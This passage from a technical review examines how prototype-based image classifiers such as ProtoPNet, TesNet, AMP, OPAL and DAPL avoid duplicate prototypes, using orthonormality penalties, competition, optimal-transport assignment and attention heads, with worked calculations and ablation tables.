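| Cosine of the pair | Angle | Distance penalty | Orthonormality penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 1.91 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.10 | 84° | 0 | 0.40 |

The orthonormality penalty is highest for nearly identical prototypes, but it rotates them apart most weakly. This makes it a poor fit for ProtoPNet's similarity score, which pulls prototypes most strongly at close range. A distance penalty fits that score better.

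Neither penalty can separate exact copies. Two identical prototypes get the same gradient from the orthonormality penalty, so they stay identical. For the distance penalty, the direction $(p_i - p_j)/d$ becomes 0/0, and the software may return zero or an error value, depending on how it computes the distance. Since projection can create exact copies, anyone who resumes training after a projection should first add a small random change to one prototype in each identical pair.

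### How strong the penalty must be

The necessary $\lambda$ depends on how hard the rest of the loss pulls duplicates together. Suppose a species has 30 training photographs, and a distance penalty has pushed one of two head prototypes 0.1 away from the heads in all of them, while the other is still there. If the network gives each photograph a 60% probability of belonging to the right species, cross-entropy pulls the displaced prototype back with a strength of

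$$\frac{30 \times 0.6 \times 19.6}{5{,}994} \approx 0.059$$

where 19.6 is the pull of ProtoPNet's score at distance 0.1 and 5,994 is the number of training photographs. The penalty pushes outwards with strength $2\lambda(1 - 0.1) = 1.8\lambda$, so the two balance at $\lambda \approx 0.033$. With a smaller $\lambda$, the prototype moves back towards the head.

Cross-entropy's pull fades as the network becomes confident, while the penalty keeps its strength. Once the network gives each photograph a 99% probability, the pull falls to 0.0015 and a $\lambda$ of 0.0008 is enough. Jia and colleagues argue instead that cross-entropy eventually outweighs any soft penalty, which is part of their case for a hard constraint. Clst does not fade in the same way, but it pulls only the nearest prototype for each photograph. The greater danger is early in training, when a weak penalty lets prototypes merge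 and projection then makes them identical. A larger $\lambda$ at the start than at the end would fit this pattern.

In models that score by cosine, the pull at close range is much weaker. At 60% confidence, thirty heads at a cosine of 0.95 would pull with a strength of about 0.0009, and an orthonormality penalty with $\lambda = 0.001$ would push back with about 0.0012. Very small penalty weights can therefore work in these models.

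Published weights are hard to compare because some penalties sum over all pairs of prototypes and others average over them. For 200 classes with ten prototypes each, a weight of 0.001 on the summed orthonormality penalty equals a weight of 18 on the average squared cosine. Copying $\lambda$ from another paper without checking whether its penalty is a sum or an average can make the penalty thousands of times too strong or too weak.

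### Orthonormality in three image models

TesNet, introduced in 2021, replaces ProtoPNet's prototypes with "basis concepts", which still correspond to patches of training images. According to *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), one of TesNet's losses pushes the concepts within each class towards right angles to one another, while others separate the classes and group similar patches. The first loss, an orthonormality penalty, covers every pair of concepts within a class, or 45 pairs for a class with ten concepts.

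TesNet is more accurate than ProtoPNet. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 81.4% for TesNet and 77.6% for ProtoPNet on cropped bird photographs with a VGG-19 backbone. But TesNet also differs in its similarity measure and its other losses. Orthonormality may account for little of the difference in accuracy, because Willard and colleagues gained so much from changing the similarity measure alone.

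*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) extended the penalty to the parts within each prototype. Each prototype consists of four or nine vectors, called prototypical parts, which can shift relative to each other to follow a bird's pose. Without a penalty, the parts inside one prototype often duplicated each other. The method therefore penalises similarity between every pair of parts in a class, whether or not they belong to the same prototype. A class with ten prototypes of four parts each has 40 vectors and 780 pairs.

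Their weight is 0.1, but each part has length $1/\sqrt{4}$ so that the whole prototype has length one. This makes the penalty on each pair 16 times smaller than it would be for parts of length one, so the equivalent weight for such parts is about 0.006.

They also trained the model with and without the penalty, using a ResNet-50 backbone on uncropped bird photographs. The margin in the table is a change to cross-entropy that makes the classes harder to separate during training.

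| Margin | Parts can move | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| No | Yes | 86.1 | 85.2 |

The penalty had almost no effect on accuracy with the margin but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points without it. The experiment did not include a count of duplicates, so it cannot show whether the penalty reduced them.

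*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) gives clearer evidence, but on simpler images. Its prototypes represent whole images, and a decoder converts each one into a picture. The method subtracts the average of a class's prototypes from each one before applying the orthonormality penalty. The penalty then acts on the differences between prototypes, so they can spread out around the centre of the class without having to be at right angles from the origin.

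After the subtraction, the $M$ vectors of a class add up to zero, so they cannot all be at right angles to each other. As a result, the penalty never falls below 1 for each class. At that minimum, the prototypes are all $\sqrt{2}$ apart. ProtoVAE's penalty therefore favours equal spacing, and a value of 1 in the training log does not mean that anything has gone wrong.

Gautam and colleagues removed parts of the loss and retrained the model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with five prototypes per digit. The "anchoring term" in the table keeps each image's code close to the prototypes of its class. The table shows averages and standard deviations over four runs.

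| Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 99.4 ± 0.1 |
| Without orthonormality penalty | 99.2 ± 0.1 |
| Without anchoring term | 58.8 ± 10.7 |
| Without either | 98.9 ± 0.1 |

Without the orthonormality penalty, the five prototypes of a digit collapsed to the centre of the class and their pictures looked alike. This is direct evidence that such a penalty can prevent collapse, although it comes only from the displayed prototypes and includes no count of duplicates. Accuracy was only 0.2 points lower without the penalty, so the collapse would have been hard to detect from accuracy alone.

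The last two rows show that adding the orthonormality penalty to a model without the anchoring term reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 58.8%. The decoded prototypes were also poor. Separating prototypes can do serious harm if nothing keeps images and prototypes close to each other.

### When prototypes leave the data

Hong and colleagues saw a related failure in ProtoryNet. When they trained it with only the accuracy and distance terms, the prototypes drifted away from the sentences they were supposed to represent, and the model overfitted. They added a term that averages the distance from each sentence to its nearest prototype.

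This term works like Clst, so it does not pull on a prototype that is not the nearest to any sentence. In a model trained on Amazon reviews, 92 of the 200 prototypes were not the nearest to any sentence in the validation set. Hong and colleagues suggest that a few prototypes covered the data and the penalty pushed the redundant ones away. This is a hypothesis, because they did not count unused prototypes in a model trained without the penalty. When they varied the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 on hotel reviews, accuracy stayed high.

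In an image model with projection, each prototype is replaced by the nearest real patch, so the user never sees a prototype that is far from all data. But the nearest patch to a stray prototype may show sky or a branch, and this would look like an improvement if we only counted duplicates.

Projection can also undo the separation. In ProtoPNet, latent patch values lie between 0 and 1, so two patches are orthogonal only if every channel that is above zero in one is exactly zero in the other. Orthonormal prototypes will therefore usually lie some distance from any real patch.

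For example, suppose two prototypes point at 0° and 90°, and the nearest training patches point at 40° and 50°. Before projection, the orthonormality penalty is 0. After projection, the prototypes are 10° apart, with a cosine of 0.98, and the penalty is 1.94 out of a possible 2. The training log would show a penalty of 0 just before projection brought the duplicates back, so the auditor should always measure duplicates after the last projection.

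ProtoVAE avoids this problem with its decoder. *ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) also drops projection, because projection changes the network suddenly and can reduce accuracy. It uses a training method that keeps each prototype associated with an image patch.

### Drawing prototypes of different classes together

Wang and colleagues' model, ST-ProtoPNet, encourages similarity between some prototypes of different classes instead of penalising it. It has a set of "trivial" prototypes that lie far from those of other classes, as in ProtoPNet. It also has a set of "support" prototypes, which an extra loss draws closer to those of other classes.

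The idea comes from support vector machines, an older type of classifier that relies on the training examples closest to the boundary between classes. Prototypes near the boundary should capture the subtle differences between similar birds. Prototypes far from it, called trivial prototypes, may capture whatever is easiest to recognise. For two albatross species, some of the trivial prototypes showed the sea.

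The extra loss changed the distances between prototype vectors as intended. With a VGG-19 backbone, the average cosine distance between prototypes of different classes was 0.73 for the support set and almost 1 for the trivial set. On uncropped bird photographs with ResNet-50, a baseline model scored 86.5%, the trivial set 87.2%, the support set 87.5% and the two together 88.0%. By at least one measure, the effect on background matches was smaller than the albatross example suggests. With VGG-19, 63.9% of the support prototypes' activation fell on the bird, compared with 63.1% for the trivial prototypes.

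The formula for the extra loss does not quite match the idea behind it. For each pair of classes, the loss raises the cosine of the least similar pair of prototypes, so it favours a weak resemblance between all the prototypes of the two classes over close matches between individual ones. If two species have identical head prototypes, identical wing prototypes and so on, the least similar pair is a head and a wing, with a cosine near 0, and the loss does not reward the part-by-part match. With five orthonormal prototypes per class, the loss is lowest when every prototype has a cosine of 0.20 with all five of the other class.

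TesNet's orthonormality penalty on prototypes of the same class also applies to both sets, with a weight of 0.001. Wang and colleagues never trained the model without this penalty. Their results support limiting a duplicate penalty to pairs within a class, because similar head prototypes for two albatross species can help a user see how the species differ.

### Two uses outside bird classification

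Vasu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning*, trained ProtoPNet to sort photographs from NASA's Curiosity rover into 19 classes, with ten prototypes per class. Many prototypes looked alike or came from the same training image. In the worst class, "night sky", they found that at most about four of the ten prototypes were unique.

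With a diversity term added at a weight of 0.04, the number of unique source images rose clearly for "night sky" and did not change for "float rock", which was already the most varied class. The paper shows the rise only as a curve, so there is no exact figure to compare with the original four. Test accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, or about 12 of the 600 test images, which could easily be random variation.

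There is a bigger problem with the formula. If we read its difference between a patch and a prototype as a distance, the term is

$$\text{Div} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z \in \text{patches}(x_i)} \max\big(\lVert z - p_j\rVert - \mu,\ 0\big)$$

The printed Div formula compares image patches with prototypes of their own class and never compares two prototypes. Lowering Div moves the nearest prototype away from the image, the reverse of what Clst does. The effect is also small. At a distance of 0.5, Clst pulls the prototype toward the image with a strength of 0.8, while Div pushes it away with a strength of 0.04. It is hard to see how this would nearly always produce more varied prototypes, so the code may differ from the printed formula. Anyone who wants to reproduce the result should start from the code or use one of the standard penalties.

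MedFormer-UR, from 2026, classifies mammograms, ultrasound images, brain scans and tissue samples. By default, its cosine penalty covers only prototypes of the same class. Sibhai and colleagues do not state the penalty's weight or test the model without the penalty. The model's accuracy on mammograms was 67.3%, compared with 62.9% for the original MedFormer, but it also adds prototypes and uncertainty estimates, so the penalty's share of the gain is unknown.

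The way MedFormer-UR combines prototype scores may reduce duplicates more than the penalty does. It adds the exponentials of the scores of a class's prototypes and takes the logarithm of the sum. Two identical prototypes that each score $E$ therefore total $E + \log 2$, or about $E + 0.69$, where ProtoPNet would give $2E$. Copying a head prototype that scores 6.5 raises the class's score by 6.5 in ProtoPNet but only 0.69 in MedFormer-UR, so a duplicate helps much less during training.

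### Penalising overlap in the image

All the penalties so far compare vectors, and vectors at right angles can still have their best match in the same place. A penalty on overlapping activation maps addresses this directly. In a simple version, we rescale each prototype's map on an image so that its values $A_k(u)$ over the cells $u$ of the grid add up to 1, and then compute

$$R_{\text{overlap}} = \sum_{k<l}\ \sum_{u} A_k(u)\,A_l(u)$$

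The penalty for a pair of maps is 1 if both concentrate on the same single cell and 0 if they concentrate on different cells. The penalty's derivative with respect to $A_k(u)$ is the sum of the other maps at $u$, so training lowers each map most where the others are strong. This penalty depends on the image, so it changes the backbone's features as well as the prototypes.

This penalty has two loopholes. First, training can lower it by blurring every map, because two completely flat maps on a 7-by-7 grid incur a penalty of only 1/49, or about 0.02. This is a good reason to add a term that concentrates each map, as Jia and colleagues do. Second, as with the Distinctiveness Score, training can lower the penalty by moving prototypes onto the background, so it also needs another term or a mask of the bird to keep them on the object.

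### Why two orthonormality penalties gave such different overlap

TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet both penalise prototypes that are not at right angles to each other, yet with five prototypes per class, Zhu and colleagues measured a Distinctiveness of 81.9% for TesNet and 10.3% for Deformable ProtoPNet. Deformable ProtoPNet also scored low on the other two backbones in the study. With three prototypes per class, it scored 1.7% and 9.2%, about as low as the original ProtoPNet.

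Part of the explanation is certain, since neither penalty measures location and so neither guarantees a high score. TesNet's penalty separates whole prototypes, while Deformable ProtoPNet's separates all their parts. A weaker published weight does not explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues may have used other settings, but at the published ones, Deformable ProtoPNet's weight of 0.1 on its shorter part vectors still pushes each pair about six times as hard as TesNet's 0.001 on vectors of length one.

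The rest is conjecture. A deformable prototype covers a wider area than a single patch, so several of them could centre on the head while their parts respond to different features of it. Their part vectors would then be orthogonal even though their boxes coincided. Donnelly and colleagues also mention that all prototypes centred on the same cell share the same shifts, which could make their regions even more alike. TesNet's other losses or its similarity measure might spread out its prototypes, with orthonormality contributing little.

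Retraining both models with the orthonormality weight set to zero would distinguish these explanations. If TesNet's Distinctiveness stayed near 80%, its penalty would not be the cause. For Deformable ProtoPNet, the cosines between part vectors after projection would show whether the penalty failed to separate the vectors or separated them without moving the regions apart.

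## Building distinctness into the model

With a soft penalty on similarity, training can still produce near-duplicate prototypes if they improve accuracy enough. Four designs from 2025 and 2026 change the model itself instead. They keep the prototype vectors at right angles, make prototypes compete for positions in the image, divide each class's patches among its prototypes, or give each prototype of a class its own set of features. In all four, two prototypes can still end up showing the same part of a bird, so the ablations, in which researchers remove one component and retrain the model, matter as much as the designs.

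### Keeping the vectors at right angles

Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), the model by Jia and colleagues, starts with ten orthonormal prototypes per class, stored as the columns of a matrix $U$. An ordinary gradient step would change their lengths and the angles between them, so the optimiser corrects every step. In its standard form, the method works like this:

1. Compute the gradient $G$ of the loss with respect to $U$.
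2. Remove the part of $G$ that would change lengths or angles, which leaves $G' = G - \tfrac{1}{2}U(U^\top G + G^\top U)$.
3. Take the step $V = U - \eta G'$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
4. Replace $V$ with the orthonormal matrix $Q$ from its QR decomposition, $V = QR$. This subtracts from each column its overlap with the columns before it and rescales every column to length one.

For example, suppose two prototypes are at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a woodpecker's head patch is at (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), and the loss pulls both prototypes towards the patch. After step 2, only the pull along the third axis remains, and moving 0.5 in that direction takes the prototypes to (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). Step 4 turns these into (0.89, 0, 0.45) and (−0.18, 0.91, 0.37), which are at right angles again. The constraint has stopped the prototypes from becoming copies, but both now match the head better,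 with their cosines to the patch rising from 0.58 to 0.77 and 0.63.

AMP's scoring rule makes this kind of sharing unprofitable. The total for class $c$ is

$$\text{total}_c = \sum_k \sigma_k \max_{z \in \text{patches}(x)} (p_k^\top z)^2$$

where $\sigma_k$ is an adjustable weight that cannot be negative. In the example, if both weights are 1, the two prototypes earn 0.77² + 0.63² = 1 point from the head, exactly what a single perfect match would earn. If one prototype matched the head perfectly and the other the wing, they would earn 2 points. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, a copy of the head prototype doubles the head's points.

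Squaring the dot product gives a patch at −0.9 the same score as one at 0.9, so a prototype can respond equally to a pattern and to its opposite. Auditors can detect this by checking the sign of each match before it is shown to a user.

AMP also switches off prototypes it does not need. After each gradient step on the cross-entropy loss (CE), it lowers every weight slightly and sets any negative result to zero:

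$$\sigma_k \leftarrow \max\Big(\sigma_k - \eta\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial \sigma_k} - \eta\lambda,\ 0\Big)$$

This rule can reduce a weight to exactly zero, which ordinary gradient descent rarely does. But at the published settings, the penalty seems too weak to do much on its own. Training runs for 100 passes over 5,994 photographs in batches of 32, or about 18,800 steps. The learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.0001. If the same learning rate applies to the weights, the penalty lowers each one by only about 0.001 over all of training. Unless the weights start close to zero, most of the reduction to zero must come from the cross-entropy loss, which probably lowers the weights of prototypes that also match other species.

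### The two spatial penalties in AMP

Since orthonormal prototypes can still respond to the same image region, Jia and colleagues add two penalties, each with a weight of 0.01. One discourages activation maps that spread over a large area. The other is the average cosine similarity between the maps of a class's active prototypes, so it falls when the maps peak in different places.

Both penalties apply a softmax to each map over the cells of the grid, so they depend on the length of the feature vectors. With a ResNet backbone, a 448-pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid. If the patches have length one, no squared match exceeds 1 and the softmax is almost flat. Two maps with single peaks in different cells then have a cosine of 0.985, compared with 1 for peaks in the same cell, so the overlap penalty hardly distinguishes the two cases. If the peak value is 10, the cosine for different cells is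 practically 0. Models with normalised features that use these penalties therefore need to scale up the maps by a constant before the softmax.

The table shows Jia and colleagues' results on CUB-200-2011 when they removed each component. All figures are percentages. Consistency measures whether a prototype matches the same body part in different images, and stability measures whether it still does when noise is added.

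| Version of AMP | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.4 | 76.8 | 49.2 |
| Without the orthonormality constraint | 85.2 | 65.0 | 44.2 |
| Without the adjustable weights | 87.9 | 75.8 | 47.6 |
| Without the penalty on spread-out maps | 87.0 | 73.2 | 47.8 |
| Without the penalty on overlapping maps | 88.1 | 74.6 | 48.6 |

The constraint matters most. Removing it lowers accuracy by 3.2 points and consistency by 11.8 points, and the results on car models follow the same pattern. Removing the overlap penalty lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, no more than the complete model's standard deviation.

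These results do not show that AMP has fewer duplicates. The main tables report accuracy, consistency, stability and two measures of whether the highlighted pixels support the decision, but they do not count duplicates or measure overlap between prototypes. High consistency does not rule out duplicates, because ten prototypes that all matched the head in every photograph would score perfectly on it. The ablation also has no version with a soft orthonormality penalty, so it does not test Jia and colleagues' central argument that only a hard constraint can withstand cross-entropy. Their comparison does include TesNet, which has such a penalty and reached 86.2% with the same backbone, but TesNet differs from AMP in other ways.

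The most direct evidence about duplicates is a study in which 50 people rated explanations from AMP, ProtoPNet and TesNet. AMP received the highest ratings for showing distinct regions, giving enough evidence to recognise the class, and leaving out irrelevant parts. Jia and colleagues present the ratings in a chart and do not describe the participants or say how many images each person rated. The results therefore support the claim that AMP's explanations look more varied, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The study also cannot separate the effect of orthonormality from the effects of the spatial penalties or of showing fewer prototypes.

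### Making prototypes compete for positions

OPAL, the model by Carretero and colleagues, has no penalties at all. It trains in a single stage with cross-entropy alone and classifies an image in four steps:

1. A learned layer turns each latent patch into 1,000 numbers, one for each of the five prototypes of the 200 species.
2. At every cell of the grid, a softmax across all 1,000 prototypes turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1.
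3. For each prototype, the model keeps the largest share it has in any cell.
4. The model rescales the list of 1,000 maxima to length one and compares it with a fixed target for each class. The target has the value $1/\sqrt{5}$ for the class's own five prototypes and zero everywhere else. The class with the nearest target is the answer.

The orthonormal prototypes are the coordinate axes of this list. Prototype 1 is (1, 0, 0, …), prototype 2 is (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. They are always at right angles, but this does not restrict the learned layer in step 1, which determines what each prototype responds to. Two prototypes with the same weights in that layer would have identical activation maps, even though their axes would still be at right angles.

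The ablation supports this. The table gives results on CUB-200-2011 in percent, all with the learned layer. A low Spatial Prototype Collapse means a class's prototypes peak in different cells. "Average" means the model averaged each prototype's shares over the grid instead of keeping the largest.

| Orthonormal targets | Competition | Pooling | Accuracy | Spatial Prototype Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
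| No | No | Maximum | 77.1 | not reported |
| No | Yes | Average | 73.7 | not reported |
| Yes | No | Average | 85.0 | not reported |
| Yes | Yes | Average | 84.0 | not reported |
| Yes | No | Maximum | 82.0 | 77.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Maximum | 85.6 | 1.7 |

The last two rows differ only in the competition, so the competition spreads the prototypes out. The targets mainly improve accuracy. Adding them to the version with competition and average pooling, for example, raised it from 73.7% to 84.0%. Carretero and colleagues report collapse scores only for versions with the targets, so it is unclear whether competition alone would spread the prototypes out.

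They also measured how well the prototypes matched labelled body parts. Removing competition and maximum pooling together lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but consistency fell from 50.5% to 40.3% and stability from 75.9% to 65.1%.

Carretero and colleagues write that competition stops one region from representing several prototypes. This claim is too strong, because a softmax limits the sum of the shares but allows several prototypes to have equal shares. Suppose all five woodpecker prototypes peak in the same cell with a share of 0.2 each. If every other prototype's maximum were zero, the rescaled list would match the woodpecker target perfectly, just as it would if each woodpecker prototype had a share of 1 in its own cell.

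The difference appears once the other prototypes have small maxima. If the other 995 each peak at 0.01, the five that share a cell have a cosine of 0.82 with the target, while five in separate cells have a cosine of 0.99. Training therefore favours separate cells without ruling out shared ones. The measured score of 1.7% suggests that this preference is strong enough in practice.

The fixed targets also require every prototype to respond. If only one of the five does, the cosine with the target can't exceed $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. This discourages the model from relying on one part, but it also encourages a prototype to match the wrong thing when its part is missing. In a photograph where a branch hides the tail, the loss falls if the tail prototype matches something else, such as the branch.

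### When a part is not in the picture

*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that tells male gazelles from females in photographs taken by automatic cameras in the wild. Each prototype is a set of 4 to 12 vectors, called members, which compete for the patches of an image. The model also has a mechanism for missing parts, since a gazelle in profile may show only one horn. Without this mechanism, competition would push the member for the other horn onto a patch of grass, and training would gradually turn it into a grass detector.

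Their remedy is an opt-out gate. If a member's best similarity to any patch is $s$, the gate multiplies its influence by

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - \alpha)/\tau}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$ at the start of training and $\tau = 0.1$. A visible horn with a similarity of 0.6 gives $g = 0.98$, while a hidden horn whose best match is 0.1 gives $g = 0.27$. The prototype's score is still an average over all its members, so a missing part lowers the score.

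The model reached a macro-F1 of 0.878, compared with 0.891 for an ordinary linear classifier on the same features. Macro-F1 is the average over the two sexes of a score that combines precision and recall. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues illustrate the gate with example images but give no accuracy figure for a model without it, so its contribution is unknown. Even with the gate, the three least influential prototypes they display responded to habitat rather than the animal. Removing the habitat prototypes and briefly retraining the model lowered macro-F1 only to 0.874.

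Members compete only within their own prototype, so separate prototypes can still repeat each other. The finished model, for example, has several horn prototypes. Boneh Shitrit and colleagues defend this repetition, arguing that horns appear at different sizes and angles and that camouflage makes them easy to miss. This is the argument from pose again, and it needs to be tested the same way, by checking whether the horn prototypes match different photographs.

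### Dividing the patches among the prototypes

Zhu and colleagues keep the pretrained transformer DINOv2 frozen and discard the background patches. For each species in a training batch, they assign every remaining patch to exactly one of that species' prototypes, and each prototype must receive about the same number of patches. They then move each prototype 1% of the way towards the average of its patches, instead of learning the prototypes by gradient descent.

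Choosing the assignment with the highest total similarity under these two rules is an optimal transport problem, like finding the cheapest way to ship goods from sources to destinations with fixed capacities. To see the effect of the equal shares, suppose a class has two prototypes, A and B, and four patches. Both prototypes started near the head, and A is slightly closer to all four patches.

| Patch | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | A's share before balancing | A's share after balancing |
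|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Head 2 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Wing 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Wing 2 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

If every patch went to its nearest prototype, A would get all four and B would get none. With equal shares, two patches have to go to B, and the best choice is the two whose similarity falls least. The drops are 0.10, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.03, so the two wing patches go to B. The total similarity is 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.46 + 0.42 = 2.64, the highest of the six ways to split the patches evenly. At the next update, B moves towards the wing and A stays with the head, so the two near-duplicates start to separate.

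Trying every split is impossible with thousands of patches, so Zhu and colleagues use the Sinkhorn algorithm. It first replaces each similarity $s$ with $e^{s/0.05}$. It then rescales the rows so that each patch's shares add up to 1, rescales the columns so that the prototypes' totals are equal, and repeats these two steps. In the table, prototype A's shares add up to 3.02 before balancing and 2.00 afterwards. Assigning each patch to the prototype with the larger share gives the same answer as the calculation by hand.

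A second stage freezes the prototypes and trains one new block inside the transformer, together with the weights of the prototypes. The loss is cross-entropy plus a term that pulls each patch towards its own prototype and away from the other prototypes of its class. The table shows the ablation results on CUB-200-2011 in percent.

| Version | Accuracy | Distinctiveness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
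| Complete | 91.02 | 96.74 | 66.40 |
| Without the two assignment rules | 9.25 | 49.47 | 4.09 |
| Without the second stage | 77.96 | 96.07 | 63.74 |
| Second stage with cross-entropy only | 90.78 | 80.41 | 55.61 |

Without the assignment rules, accuracy falls to 9.25%. Duplicates alone cannot explain such a large drop, because ProtoPNet had a much lower Distinctiveness in the same study and still reached 88.2%. The prototypes must have failed to describe their species at all. This may be because a prototype that receives no patches, like B in the example, never moves from its starting point. Zhu and colleagues removed both rules together, so the result doesn't show how much the equal shares contribute.

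The last row shows that training can reduce the distinctness. Training the new block with cross-entropy alone raised accuracy by 13 points but lowered Distinctiveness by 16. Adding a soft penalty to the loss kept Distinctiveness high at about the same accuracy, so the complete method depends on that penalty as well as on the clustering.

### What equal shares do to a beak

A bird's parts differ in size, so giving each prototype an equal share of the patches can leave a small part without a prototype. Suppose a bird covers 100 patches and its species has five prototypes, so each must receive 20. The beak covers only two patches. A prototype that receives both still needs 18 more, probably from the face. If the beak and the face are at right angles in the feature space, the average of the 20 patches has a cosine of 0.11 with the beak and 0.99 with the face, which makes it a prototype of the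 face.

Large parts have the opposite problem. A wing that covers 40 patches has to be split between two prototypes, even if it looks the same all over. The two prototypes would have different patches, but their averages could be very close, and a user would see two wing prototypes. Assigning each patch to one prototype therefore does not guarantee distinct prototypes. Using 50 prototypes would give the beak one of its own, but the wing would then have 20.

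The balancing happens within a training batch, which may contain only a few photographs of a species. If these are all close-ups of the head, the tail prototype still receives a fifth of the patches. Each update moves a prototype by only 1%, so an occasional batch like this does little harm.

These effects may be milder in practice than the arithmetic suggests. In the example images that Zhu and colleagues show, the prototypes cover the head, wing, tail and even the legs, which are small. An auditor can check by counting how many patches of each labelled part went to each prototype.

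*P²OT* (2024), a method for clustering whole images, offers a possible improvement. Clustering methods commonly require equal cluster sizes to keep all the data from ending up in one cluster, according to the paper, but this requirement fits poorly when some categories are much larger than others. *P²OT* replaces it with a penalty on uneven sizes, and it outperformed several methods that encourage equal sizes. For bird parts, a similar penalty could allow a small beak cluster beside a large wing cluster.

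### One attention head per prototype

In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright place a self-attention layer between the backbone and the prototypes. For each cell of the grid, an attention head computes a weighted average of features from all the cells, with weights that depend on how well the cells' features match. Their model, DAPL, has ten heads, each with its own learned parameters and its own output grid of 16-number vectors. Every class has ten prototypes. The model uses ProtoPNet's similarity formula to compare prototype 1 of each class only with the output of head 1, prototype 2 only with the output of head 2, and so on.

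Lin and Wright argue in the main text that attention heads specialise in different visual patterns without being told to, and that the one-to-one pairing guarantees that the prototypes do so too. Their appendix is more cautious. It concedes that the pairing "alone does not guarantee" distinct prototypes, because several heads may converge on a feature that identifies the species well. They therefore add a contrastive loss. For head $h$, a prototype $i$ that belongs to it and a prototype $k$ that belongs to another head, the loss is

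$$\max(0,\ m - s_{h,i} + s_{h,k})$$

where $s_{h,i}$ is the similarity score between the head's output and the prototype, and $m$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero when the head matches its own prototypes better than those of other heads by at least the margin.

Even with this loss, two heads can show the same part. Suppose head 1 represents the beak as (1, 0) and head 2 represents it as (0, 1), and each head's prototype is an exact copy of its own vector. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, each head scores 9.2 against its own prototype and 0.4 against the other. The loss is zero for any margin up to 8.8, although both prototypes show the beak. The numbers from different heads have no common meaning, so comparing the vectors would not reveal the duplicate. An auditor has to compare regions or responses instead.

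Lin and Wright varied the weight of the contrastive loss and measured Coverage, their score for how well the prototypes match labelled body parts. Coverage was 0.523 at a weight of 0.01, 0.600 at 0.5, and between 0.434 and 0.579 at weights of 1 or more. They conclude that the architecture alone gives too little diversity. Even at a weight of 0.01, however, Coverage was higher than ProtoPNet's 0.443, so the attention layer may help by itself.

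Both conclusions are uncertain. The study includes no run without the loss, and Coverage measures contact with body parts rather than duplication. Coverage also varied in the study's other experiments, from 0.589 without a penalty for matching the background to 0.446 with a weak penalty and 0.596 with a stronger one. The 0.08 difference between two settings of the contrastive loss is smaller than that variation.

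Research on transformers gives little support to the idea that heads specialise reliably on their own. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) examined the 16 heads in the last layer of a transformer trained with DINOv2's method. On average across the ImageNet validation images, most heads concentrated on the centre. The heads spread to different positions only after Nozawa and colleagues added a loss that ties selected heads to a chosen region of the image. Combining this loss with a second one improved the separation of objects from background but slightly lowered classification performance.

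*Patch Pruning Strategy Based on Robust Statistical Measures of Attention Weight Diversity* (2025) likewise notes that heads often attend to similar features and that researchers add penalties to make them differ. In a mathematical model from *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), some heads specialise in stages during training while others remain redundant, which is consistent with both sides of the argument. None of these studies tested heads paired with prototypes, but they make it likely that DAPL needs its added loss.

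The attention layer also makes the explanation harder to interpret. Each output vector is an average over the whole image, so a match at one cell does not show that the evidence came from that cell. In an extreme case, a head could copy the beak's features to every cell. The prototype would then match equally well everywhere, and the peak of its activation map would be arbitrary. To find the source of a match, an auditor should inspect the attention weights as well as the activation map.

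### What the designs need and what they display

All four models learn which parts matter from class labels alone, but their other requirements differ. The table describes the versions tested on CUB-200-2011.

| Model | Backbone | Object outlines | Prototypes per class | Displayed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | Pretrained convolutional network, trained further | Not needed | Ten at the start, some switched off | Training patch with the strongest response |
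| OPAL | Pretrained convolutional network, trained further | Not needed | Five, fixed | Cells where the prototype peaks in the test image and in others of the class |
| Zhu and colleagues | Frozen self-supervised transformer with one new block | Not needed, background removed automatically | Three or five, fixed | Training patch nearest to the cluster average |
| DAPL | Convolutional network with an attention layer | Needed for the version that penalises background | Ten, fixed | Training patch that replaced the prototype |

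Jia et al. and Carretero et al. also cropped the bird photographs to the labelled boxes. The best version of DAPL needs object outlines, which could rule it out for many datasets. CUB-200-2011 comes with outlines, and for face images Lin and Wright made their own by combining a landmark detector with a segmentation model. They describe pruning prototypes whose background share is below 0.3, but that would remove the good ones, so they presumably mean above 0.3.

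Zhu and colleagues' method depends most on the pretrained features, because its prototypes are averages of features from the frozen transformer. If the transformer gives similar features to two parts that an expert would distinguish, clustering can't separate them. OPAL works with several convolutional backbones, but Carretero and colleagues leave extending it to transformers for future work.

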